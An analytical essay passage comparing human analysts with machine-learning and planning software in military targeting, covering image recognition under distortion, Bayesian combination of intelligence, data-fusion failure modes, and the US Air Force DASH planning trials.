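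Picking the best of 58 models separately for each distortion makes machines look somewhat better than they would in use, because a weapon carries one model, which has to handle every distortion. Most of the models still did worse than people on mosaics and glitched images. Choosing the best student has a similar effect, but there were fewer students to choose from. Li and colleagues also suspect that the models used background pixels as clues. That is harmless when water helps to identify a boat, but it could lead a model to mistake a civilian lorry parked at an army depot for a military one.

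The researchers then retrained one large model on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions.

| Type of image | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

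The distorted pictures had contained enough information for recognition, but the model had lacked training on them. Its performance on ordinary photographs barely fell. However, the researchers knew exactly which distortions to expect and could produce as many examples as they liked. An army facing a new kind of camouflage has neither advantage.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether people and machines get the same pictures wrong. Both studies measured this with error consistency, which is 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 when their failures overlap only as much as expected by chance. If two observers are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of pictures. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 80 percent of pictures, error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or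 about 0.38. Error consistency between people and the models on LAION-C ranged from 0 to 0.4.

In the 2021 study, most models made similar errors, even when their designs and training methods were quite different. A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than one might hope.

Training a model to withstand one threat can make it more vulnerable to another. Geirhos and colleagues tested five models trained to resist adversarial examples. The stronger this training was, the worse the models coped with random damage to the picture. Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees caused a 50 percent drop in accuracy, which matters for target recognition because a vehicle seen from above can point in any direction.

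### From photographs to overhead images

In the laboratory photographs, the object is usually large and near the middle. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the NGA, explained in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that his agency's task is harder than matching travellers to their passports, because a face fills about 80 percent of an airport camera's view, while the agency's targets take up an "infinitesimal" part of its images. A tank ten metres long and four metres wide would occupy 0.00004 percent of an image ten kilometres square. The model has to find the tank before it can label it, and anything else in the image could cause a false alarm.

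Evidence on overhead images is much thinner. Innodata, a company that sells data services to AI developers, tested general-purpose models on satellite pictures of aircraft. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with nearly 88 percent accuracy at counting the aircraft and about 55 percent at classifying them. Most of the others scored only 25 to 33 percent on classification. They often confused large and small civil transport aircraft. Telling these apart depends on size, which a model has little basis for judging unless it knows how many metres a pixel covers. Google has since released several newer versions of Flash. The 55 percent is also hard to interpret without a trained analyst's score on the same images.

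Unlike Innodata's test, *Is AI currently capable of identifying wild oysters?* includes human scores. It compared people with a model called ODYSSEE at identifying live oysters in underwater pictures. The model was right 63 percent of the time, experts 74 percent and non-experts 75 percent. The model took 40 seconds, while the experts averaged more than two hours and the non-experts four and a half. Better images made people more accurate but the model less accurate.

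The researchers expect that training on higher-quality images will help, which suggests that the clear pictures were the ones that differed from this model's training data. Fog, darkness and blur make recognition harder for people, but a model may do worse in any conditions its training set lacked, even when the change is a sharper camera. An army that tests its software only in bad weather could miss a failure that appears after it upgrades its sensors.

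None of these experiments used infrared or radar images, and no comparable test of people against current models on such images appears to be public. The results from photographs may not carry over. People have a lifetime of practice at seeing the kinds of scenes photographs show, but a radar image records reflected radio waves and looks quite unlike what the eye would see. Analysts have to learn to read radar images, so their advantage over a machine is probably smaller than with photographs.

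### Camouflage and jamming in Ukraine

Public evidence about target recognition in the war in Ukraine is mostly testimony, although the war should provide the best evidence about recognition in combat, since both sides hide their equipment and jam each other's drones. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged.

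Matviyuk sells such drones, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. But his figure is a rough estimate. Camouflage also fools human operators, and he didn't say how many of the same targets they would find. Military Times writes that the Pentagon's Maven figures support him, but those figures concern weather and visibility, not camouflage.

Matviyuk also thinks autonomous targeting works well in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. But to protect civilians, his company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, as do all the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times. He wants to reduce the operator's role over time.

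Some drones use software only for the last stretch of the flight, a method called automated terminal guidance. The operator picks a target on the video feed, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming or terrain cuts the radio link. This software should be less vulnerable to distribution shift than software that searches for targets, because it only has to follow a shape that a person chose seconds earlier.

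Measured hit rates for terminal guidance under jamming don't seem to be public. Even if they were, they would be weak evidence of whether people or machines recognise targets better, because a pilot who has lost the video feed can't steer at all, and software that hits one time in three would still be an improvement. That improvement would be a reason to let the machine finish an attack that a person has started, though the person could then no longer call it off.

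### Where machines have the advantage

Maven uses radar and infrared data to detect objects through cloud and other obstructions. This advantage comes partly from the sensors, since an analyst can also look at a radar image. But a model can process several bands at once, while a person usually needs to see each kind of data as a separate picture.

Machines can also get through far more material than analysts can. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of Maxar's imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, computer vision helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in one year. Without the machine, nobody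 would look at most of these images, so a model that finds 60 percent of the tanks in them is better than an analyst who would find 84 percent but has no time to look.

Software also doesn't get tired or distracted. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Detecting the vehicle didn't help anyone judge whether the men inside were fighters.

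People can miss slow changes as well as sudden ones. Before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, analysts overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, according to former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Computer vision can compare old and new images pixel by pixel if someone runs the comparison.

Developers can retrain a model and send the new version to every unit that uses it, whereas analysts have to learn one by one. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. A small adjustment can take only days if suitable images are available, but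 they are often hard to get. According to the review of Manson's book, a single algorithm needs about 10,000 accurately labelled images, and pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to find than pictures of pedestrians. Developers can generate artificial images to fill the gap if they know what the new conditions look like.

Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps were the ones who noticed that something had changed. Until developers fix a fault like this, every copy of the model is likely to make the same mistake. But a soldier who discovers that the enemy has started hiding tanks under hay can tell the rest of the unit the same evening.

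## Who combines many sources of information better?

When the relevant facts have already been recorded, simple formulas have matched or beaten experts in almost every study that compared them. This counts against the claim, also made by defenders of human control, that people combine evidence from many sources better than machines do. People are better at deciding which facts matter, and sometimes they know a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, universities and courts, so it applies only indirectly to targeting.

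### The odds rule

Probability theory has an exact rule for combining independent pieces of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of source 1 × likelihood ratio of source 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before anyone looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A source's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting its evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives a probability.

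In an invented example, 10 percent of the buildings in a district have a military use, so the prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 9. An old database entry lists one building as military (likelihood ratio 6), and an intercept also points to it (likelihood ratio 3). Then someone finds a satellite image of a playground in the yard. Playgrounds are 20 times as common at civilian buildings as at military ones, so the likelihood ratio for the playground is 0.05.

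| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability of military use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 10% |
| Database entry | 1/9 × 6 = 0.67 | 40% |
| Database entry and intercept | 0.67 × 3 = 2 | 67% |
| Database entry, intercept and playground | 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 | 9% |

The 67 percent is correct only if the database entry and the intercept are independent. If both repeat one informant's report, only one of them counts, and the probability is 40 percent. If the sources are partly dependent, the second ratio has to take the first piece of evidence as given. For example, if the intercept is only 1.5 times as likely for a military building once the database entry is known, the probability is 50 percent.

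A missing source can cause a larger error than double counting. Without the playground image, 67 percent is the right answer given the remaining evidence, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem. Someone who has the image but badly misjudges the other two sources, using ratios of 4 and 2, gets about 4 percent, which is much closer to the correct 9 percent.

Medical researchers can estimate the ratios by counting how often a symptom occurs in patients with and without a disease. An army rarely has a large set of buildings whose true use it later confirmed, so its ratios will often be guesses.

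### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of studies in which experts and formulas made predictions about the same people. The experts formed an impression from the facts, while the formulas combined them in a fixed way, such as by adding up scores. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recall that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of the roughly 20 such studies that existed at the time. Meehl had originally counted one study as a win for the experts, but its statistics were inflated and it should have been a tie.

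In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new university students. A formula predicted the same grades using only an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less accurately.

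The largest body of evidence is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, including diagnosis, parole violations and success in training. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts. By Grove and Meehl's count, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in 64.

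A study counted as a win only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct, a cut-off that Grove and Meehl call somewhat arbitrary. Grove and colleagues found that the formula had a substantial advantage in 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. The 64 studies are 47 percent of the total, the top of that range, so it is safer to conclude that formulas usually do at least as well as experts than that they win half the time.

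The experts had an advantage in most of the studies, because they had all the formula's information and more, and in no study did they have less. The amount of training or experience they had made little difference to how well they did against the formula. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field in which experts are reliably better.

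But the meta-analysis left out some comparisons in which experts could decline to judge the hard cases while the formula had to judge them all. This was sensible, since the experts could have scored well by judging only the easy ones. In targeting, however, declining to judge is often right, because an analyst who says the evidence is too thin may prevent a wrongful attack. These studies weren't designed to give credit for that.

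Figures about other buildings are relevant to a decision about one target, though officers might object that every target is unique. Grove and Meehl answer the same objection from clinicians with the example of a prisoner whose captor forces him to play Russian roulette. He can choose a revolver with one bullet and five empty chambers or one with five bullets and one empty chamber. He has an excellent reason to choose the first, even though he will play only once.

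They concede that it can be hard to decide which group a case belongs to. For example, 10 percent of all buildings in the district might be in military use, compared with 30 percent of walled compounds and 2 percent of buildings on streets with a school. One building could belong to all three groups, and the odds rule can't determine which one to use for the prior. With the same database entry and intercept, the probability of military use would be 67 percent using the first group, 89 percent using the second and 27 percent using the third.

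The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further than most in arguing that experts making some high-stakes judgements should ignore most of the evidence and use a simple formula. They admit that finding such a formula takes expertise. A formula for targeting would also require many past cases with known answers.

### Choosing the facts and adding them up

Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are good at choosing which facts to look at and rating what they see, but lose to formulas because they are bad at combining the ratings. His clearest example is a study of 193 patients who all died of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Expert doctors examined tissue samples, rated several features of each and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors'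 ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

Kuncel (2013) interprets the later reviews similarly, concluding that people collect information effectively but combine it less well. This complicates the 1951 list by Fitts's group, which assigned judgement to people and calculation to machines, because much of what looks like judgement may be calculation that people do badly in their heads.

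Even crude formulas did well. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes showed that equal weights often work too, once the facts are on a common scale. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in five studies, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Task | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Equal weights |
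|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| The value of ellipses, from size, shape and greyness | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

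The middle column comes from formulas that Dawes and others fitted to the judges' decisions. These formulas were more accurate than the judges, probably because a formula treats the same facts the same way every time, whereas a person's answer can change with mood or the order of the files. The admissions result is the most striking but also the least certain, since the committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students.

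The odds rule helps to explain why adding scores works. Multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so a formula that adds scores can follow the rule exactly if the sources are independent and the scores are right. Weights that are somewhat wrong usually do little harm. Dawes notes that for two unrelated facts X and Y, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are reversed.

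Equal weights can still fail when one fact is far stronger than the rest, as they would in the building example. The database entry and the intercept would each add a point and the playground would subtract one, so the building would score as more suspicious than average. The correct probability is slightly below average, because the playground is stronger evidence than the other two combined.

They also matter when a fact starts to suggest the opposite of what it did before. Dawes's result holds only if each fact keeps pointing toward the same conclusion. A formula that adds a point for every pickup truck will mislead once families, not fighters, are driving the pickups. An enemy who learns that pickups attract attacks will stop using them, whereas patients don't usually change their symptoms to defeat a doctor's formula. This is the main reason for doubting that the results from clinics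 and universities carry over to war.

One of Dawes's examples concerns lethal force. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet more likely to stop a person from shooting back. Opponents said it would cause far worse injuries, and each side found ballistics experts to support its position. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and settled on three criteria: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three, and because the policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. The city council accepted the winning bullet, which had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people seriously.

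Equal weighting probably contributed little to the success. All but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, and any sensible weighting would have led to one of those eight. It helped more that the politicians stopped arguing about ballistics and the experts stopped making policy. A commander choosing a weapon for a strike could likewise leave the estimates of blast and casualties to software. How much risk to civilians is acceptable would remain a question of law and values, which can't be answered with data about past strikes.

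### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. In the odds rule, the broken leg has a very small likelihood ratio. A ratio of 0.01 would lower the chance from 90 percent to about 8 percent.

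The formula's designers could add a variable for broken legs, but they can't anticipate every rare event that might matter. The playground is a broken-leg fact if the targeting database has no field for playgrounds. A person who sees the playground in the image will understand at once what it means, without statistics on playgrounds.

People see decisive facts, like the broken leg, where there are none. If such facts were common and experts recognised them reliably, experts would have won far more than 8 of the 136 studies, because in most of them they had information that the formula lacked. But the studies measured average accuracy over ordinary cases. An expert who was slightly worse on most cases but caught one disaster in a thousand would have lost, yet might still be worth having in a targeting cell.

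In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When overriding it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data come from one US city, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

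The study's records had a gap, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Targeting has a similar gap, because a commander who rejects a recommended strike may never find out whether the building was a command post.

Overruling a formula's yes-or-no answers improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. A person who reverses 100 of its answers at random will, on average, spoil 80 correct answers and fix 20 wrong ones, which lowers the total to 740. If they instead reverse only the 20 cases in which they know a decisive fact, and are right every time, the total rises to 820.

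For a strike, the consequences of a wrong override matter as well as how often officers make one. If an officer wrongly calls off an attack, the army loses a target that it may be able to attack later, whereas people die if he wrongly orders an attack that the software advised against. It could therefore make sense to let officers veto attacks freely but require strong evidence before they override a warning, even if they are no better than the judges.

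An army could also find out which officers resemble the successful 10 percent by recording each override, its reason and what investigators later learned. Grove and Meehl say that a clinician who claims to be better than the formula needs a record of past predictions to prove it. Rank or years of service would be a poor substitute for that record, because experience made little difference in the studies they reviewed.

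### Sight, touch and written reports

People combine some kinds of information extremely well. Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, asked how people judge an object's height when they can both see and feel it. They first measured how much each person's estimates varied with sight alone and with touch alone. From this they calculated how an ideal observer would combine the two, giving more weight to the less variable sense:

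weight of sight = (1 ÷ variance of sight) ÷ (1 ÷ variance of sight + 1 ÷ variance of touch)

The variance is the square of the typical error. If sight is typically off by 2 millimetres and touch by 4, sight should get 80 percent of the weight and touch 20 percent. The combined estimate is then typically off by about 1.8 millimetres, which is better than either sense alone. The people in the experiment behaved very much like this ideal observer.

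This task is very different from those in the studies of doctors and admissions committees, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Sight and touch both give an estimate of height, whereas an analyst has to weigh an intercepted communication against a photograph, with no common unit for comparing them. People also practise using their eyes and hands together all day from infancy and quickly notice when they misjudge something. An analyst may wait months to learn whether an assessment was right, or never find out.

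People can also usually tell easily that they are seeing and feeling the same object. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) point out that the near-optimal results came from experiments in which the visual and touch signals coincided in space. Two written reports about "the compound near the bridge" lack that spatial cue, so the analyst has to work out whether they refer to the same compound.

Ernst (2006) names two benefits of having more than one source: if one fails, another can take its place, and the combined estimate can be more reliable than any single one. The second benefit depends on the sources having different errors, as sight and touch mostly do. Two intelligence reports that go back to one informant share the same errors.

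People are superb at combining what they see and feel, but this is weak evidence that they combine intelligence well. It is a somewhat better argument for keeping a soldier's senses involved when he is at the scene, where he can look, listen and move to get a better view. A supervisor at a distant console has mostly symbols and text.

### How software fuses data, and how it fails

Software that tracks objects with several sensors typically aligns the data, then matches observations to objects, estimates where each object is and assesses what the objects are doing.

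Alignment converts all the readings to the same time and map coordinates. A lorry travelling at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds, so a radar reading and a drone image taken 20 seconds apart will show it in different places even if both are perfectly accurate. The software moves the older position forward along the lorry's likely path before comparing the two.

Association means deciding which observations belong to the same object. Suppose that after alignment the radar puts a lorry 1,000 metres along a road, with a typical error of 30 metres, and the drone puts one at 1,080 metres, with a typical error of 10. The typical error in the difference is the square root of 30² + 10², or about 32 metres, so the 80-metre gap is about 2.5 times the typical error. If both sensors saw the same lorry, a gap at least that large would occur only about once in 90 cases. A program that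 tolerates gaps of up to three times the typical error will merge the observations into one lorry, while a program that tolerates only twice that error will keep two.

If the program merges them, it estimates the position with the same formula that Ernst and Banks used for sight and touch. The drone gets 90 percent of the weight, which puts the lorry at 1,072 metres with a typical error of about 9.5 metres. The software can repeat this calculation for thousands of objects every second, which no person could do, so the machine's superiority at this step isn't in serious doubt.

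Assessment means working out what the lorry is doing there, for example whether it is supplying a rocket launcher or a bakery. It is the least mechanical of the four steps, because the answer can depend on local habits, the time of day and reports that contain no coordinates.

A wrong association can ruin the result without increasing the error the software reports. If there were really two lorries, and an intercept had linked a commander's phone to the one on radar, the screen would show a single lorry after the merger, with a commander's phone and a clear video picture, located to within about ten metres. The picture and the position would belong mostly to the other lorry. The software calculates the figure of 9.5 metres as if both observations certainly came from the same vehicle.

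Old data cause a different problem. Tracking software usually makes its estimate of a moving object less certain as time passes, but an entry in a database of buildings can look the same after ten years as on the first day. If many military sites have since moved, and the ratio for the old entry in the building example has therefore fallen from 6 to 1.5, the entry and the intercept together give a probability of 33 percent, not 67.

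Sources may also share an error. Suppose each of four sensors has its own random error of 10 metres, and all four use a map that is off by about 20 metres. Averaging them reduces the random error to 5 metres but doesn't reduce the map error, so the result is off by about 21 metres. Software that treats the sensors as independent will report an error of about 11 metres. A network can create the same problem when one unit sends a track to another, later receives it back, and treats it as new confirmation.

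Engineers have partial remedies. The software can attach a record of origin to every report so that later programs can detect repeats. When the origin is unknown, engineers can use a cautious method called covariance intersection, which does not assume that the sources are independent. When it combines two estimates of a single distance, the stated precision of the result is no higher than that of the better estimate. Like counting only the stronger report in the building example, this wastes information when the sources are independent.

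No method of combining data can make up for a fact that nobody entered, or that was stored where neither the software nor the planners look, as reportedly happened with an analyst's note before the strike on the school in Minab. People have the advantage of being able to ask questions. An analyst who finds it odd that two reports use the same phrase can call the people who wrote them. But this takes time, and an analyst with eighty targets to review before morning may not do it.

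### Language models and conflicting reports

Fusion software has long had difficulty with written reports because its equations require numbers. Someone first had to read each report and turn it into a rating, a task Dawes thought people did well. Large language models can now read the reports, along with old messages, inspection records and news in several languages. A model might find a single sentence about a playground in a file that no analyst had time to finish.

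The studies that favoured formulas don't show that a language model would correctly combine what it reads. Those formulas did well partly because they always gave the same answer to the same facts. A language model's answer can depend on the wording of the question, the order of the documents and chance, so it may have some of the inconsistency that made human judges less accurate than formulas built to imitate them. It could be safer to have the language model pick out the facts and their sources, then combine them with a formula whose weights people can inspect. Dawes's results make that plausible, but they come from human raters, and a language model may make different mistakes when it turns text into ratings.

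The building example could serve as a test. Researchers would write a file with a known answer, include the same informant's report five times in different words, and ask for the probability of military use after each one. A reader who recognizes the repeats should stay at 40 percent, while one who treats them as independent would end up above 99 percent. Researchers would also change only the date of the database entry to see whether the reader discounts old information, and remove the satellite image to see whether the reader asks for one before answering.

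No such test comparing trained analysts with current models seems to be public. It would cost much less than a field trial and wouldn't require classified intelligence, because the researchers would write the files themselves.

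## What have military trials of people against planning software found?

The most direct public comparison of military staff with planning software is a 2025 US Air Force trial, in which 97 percent of the best program's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. The problems were outside the people's normal training, so the result counts against the claim that people cope better with unfamiliar situations. But the Air Force has published its figures only in press releases and interviews, and the software had cleaner information than it would have in a war. In other tests, language models missed a good deal when they had to work out a problem from contradictory documents, and in crisis wargames they often chose differently from people.

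### The DASH trials

The Air Force calls these trials DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The team behind its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect air and space forces during operations, runs them at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Many of the participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. Canadians took part in the first and third trials, and Britons in the third. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the third trial included both junior and senior operators.

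Companies and Air Force programmers wrote the software, taking two weeks or less in the first two trials. Each trial covered one step of planning. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, an Air Force press release by Deb Henley, defines the three steps. In DASH-1, the software recommended possible actions against a target. In DASH-2, it ranked the weapons that could carry out an action. In DASH-3, it added the supporting forces and produced a full course of action, a plan that assigns forces and weapons to a task in sequence.

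| Trial | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions, errors "on par" |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, accuracy "on par" |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | 48% of plans valid, in about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best program, in under a minute |

An invented example shows why software might be good at the third step. Suppose a bomber can take any of four routes, with any of three tankers, five jamming aircraft and six launch times. That makes 360 combinations, and a planner would have to check each one for fuel, timing and exposure to air defences. Software can check them all in seconds, while a crew will probably consider only a few that resemble plans it already knows.

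### Three times as many solutions

In DASH-1, crews worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes initial results from Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team at the time. Crews with the software made decisions seven times as fast. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said its errors were "on par with human error".

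The crews used the software second, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed, though it is unlikely to make anyone seven times as fast. By "on par", Cannon could mean that the software had the same error rate as the people or that it made the same number of errors. If people produced 20 valid solutions and 5 invalid ones, software with the same error rate and 60 valid solutions would also produce 15 invalid ones, giving the crew three times as many bad options to weed out. If the number of errors was the same, the software was considerably more accurate than the people. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* repeats his phrase but gives no error rate either.

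### Ten plans in eight seconds

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team, told reporters that in DASH-2 staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan.

But the general added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he described a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Such a mistake is harder for a reviewer to catch than an absurd one, because the plan looks normal unless the reviewer thinks of the cloud.

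The Air Force had been more positive a few days earlier, when Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". She and the general could both be right, since people also produce unworkable plans, but neither gave an error rate for the people. The only figure for the software comes from a single case, in which 70 percent of its recommendations were valid. Henley writes that one correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent, but that is an estimate.

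It is also uncertain how much faster the machines were. ExecutiveGov reported that Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, said they were "16-fold faster", but going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement. He may have been averaging over several programs or including the time people needed to respond.

Two of the companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would not work. In practice nobody would check them all, since an officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours. According to DefenseScoop, the companies' task was to give the operator a ranked list, so the most useful figure would be how often the first few entries were valid. The Air Force doesn't seem to have published that figure.

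### 97 percent against 48

Six companies and one in-house team built software for DASH-3. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund as saying the best program's plans showed 97 percent "viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, that the trial deliberately took people outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but they also had to plan for space, cyber and electronic warfare. Their problems included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. They had an hour, and the organisers put them under pressure on purpose. One enlisted participant had two years of training and no experience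 with electronic warfare. The computer networks and data were also unclassified substitutes for the ones they normally used.

The scenario was also unfamiliar to the software, which makes DASH-3 a rare military test of how both people and software handle novelty. Everyone received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers and their chances of defeating particular targets. According to Ohlund, people often became overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read, but "the computer does not forget". If so, many of the invalid plans came from poor recall rather than poor judgement. A searchable copy of the tables might have helped the crews a good deal, but nobody seems to have tested this.

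The winning software also had help from its developers, who had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives" so that the program could use them. They did part of the adapting for the program, under less pressure than the crews, so the 97 percent is a result for the program and its developers together. A headquarters that receives new spreadsheets in the middle of a battle might not have those developers available.

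The Air Force published only the best program's score. If seven programs each had a true success rate of 90 percent and each submitted 30 plans, luck would raise the best score to about 97 percent on average. Luck of that size couldn't explain the difference between 97 and 48 percent, but it is a reason to expect a somewhat lower score from the same program next time. The other programs may have been much worse.

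The number of plans is also unpublished. If the percentages are simple shares of plans, the software must have produced at least 29 plans and people at least 21, because no smaller numbers could give shares that round to 97 and 48 percent. Even with so few plans, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap if the plans were independent. They may not have been, since a crew that misread one table could have repeated the mistake in every plan.

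More seriously, officials haven't published the criteria for a valid plan, named the judges or said whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Ohlund's team leads the programme that would use these tools, so it has an interest in a good result. But he volunteered most of the caveats himself, which makes the figures somewhat more believable. Fuller records probably exist, because the first trial's announcement on SAM Daily (2025) promised to share the results with government stakeholders.

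A "valid" plan also wasn't necessarily finished. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. DASH-3 may have been easier than DASH-2 in one respect, because the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, which had caused the one error the general described. Staff instead introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund said that none of the programs was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

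The Air Force has published no comparison of accuracy since then. In May 2026 it combined software for all three steps in one trial. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool it could now do five or six. The analysis of the data was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared in July. Another DASH took place that month, and ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on the operators' workload but not on how many plans were valid.

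### Working out what the problem is

The DASH crews and programs received problems that someone had already defined. In a real headquarters, the staff must first read orders, intelligence and legal advice and decide what the task is, a stage called mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on this stage, using ten invented crises. For each crisis, a model received ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts had written 1,257 yes-or-no requirements for the briefs.

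The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the requirements. On average, the models met 58 percent of requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine several facts and 33 percent when they had to infer it. One crisis combines an American mission to protect Cuban civilians with an order to prepare plans for regime change. No document points out the tension between them, but a good brief would warn that the two must stay separate because otherwise the mission will look like an invasion.

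At least 60 percent of the failures were omissions, which make the briefs hard to check because a reader who hasn't studied the documents won't notice what is missing. The briefs also contained about four listed mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact. If a planner passed that mistake on to software like the DASH programs, the software would build a valid plan on it.

These results don't show that people are better at mission analysis. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs to compare with the models' briefs, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. A staff working for an hour might miss even more than the models did.

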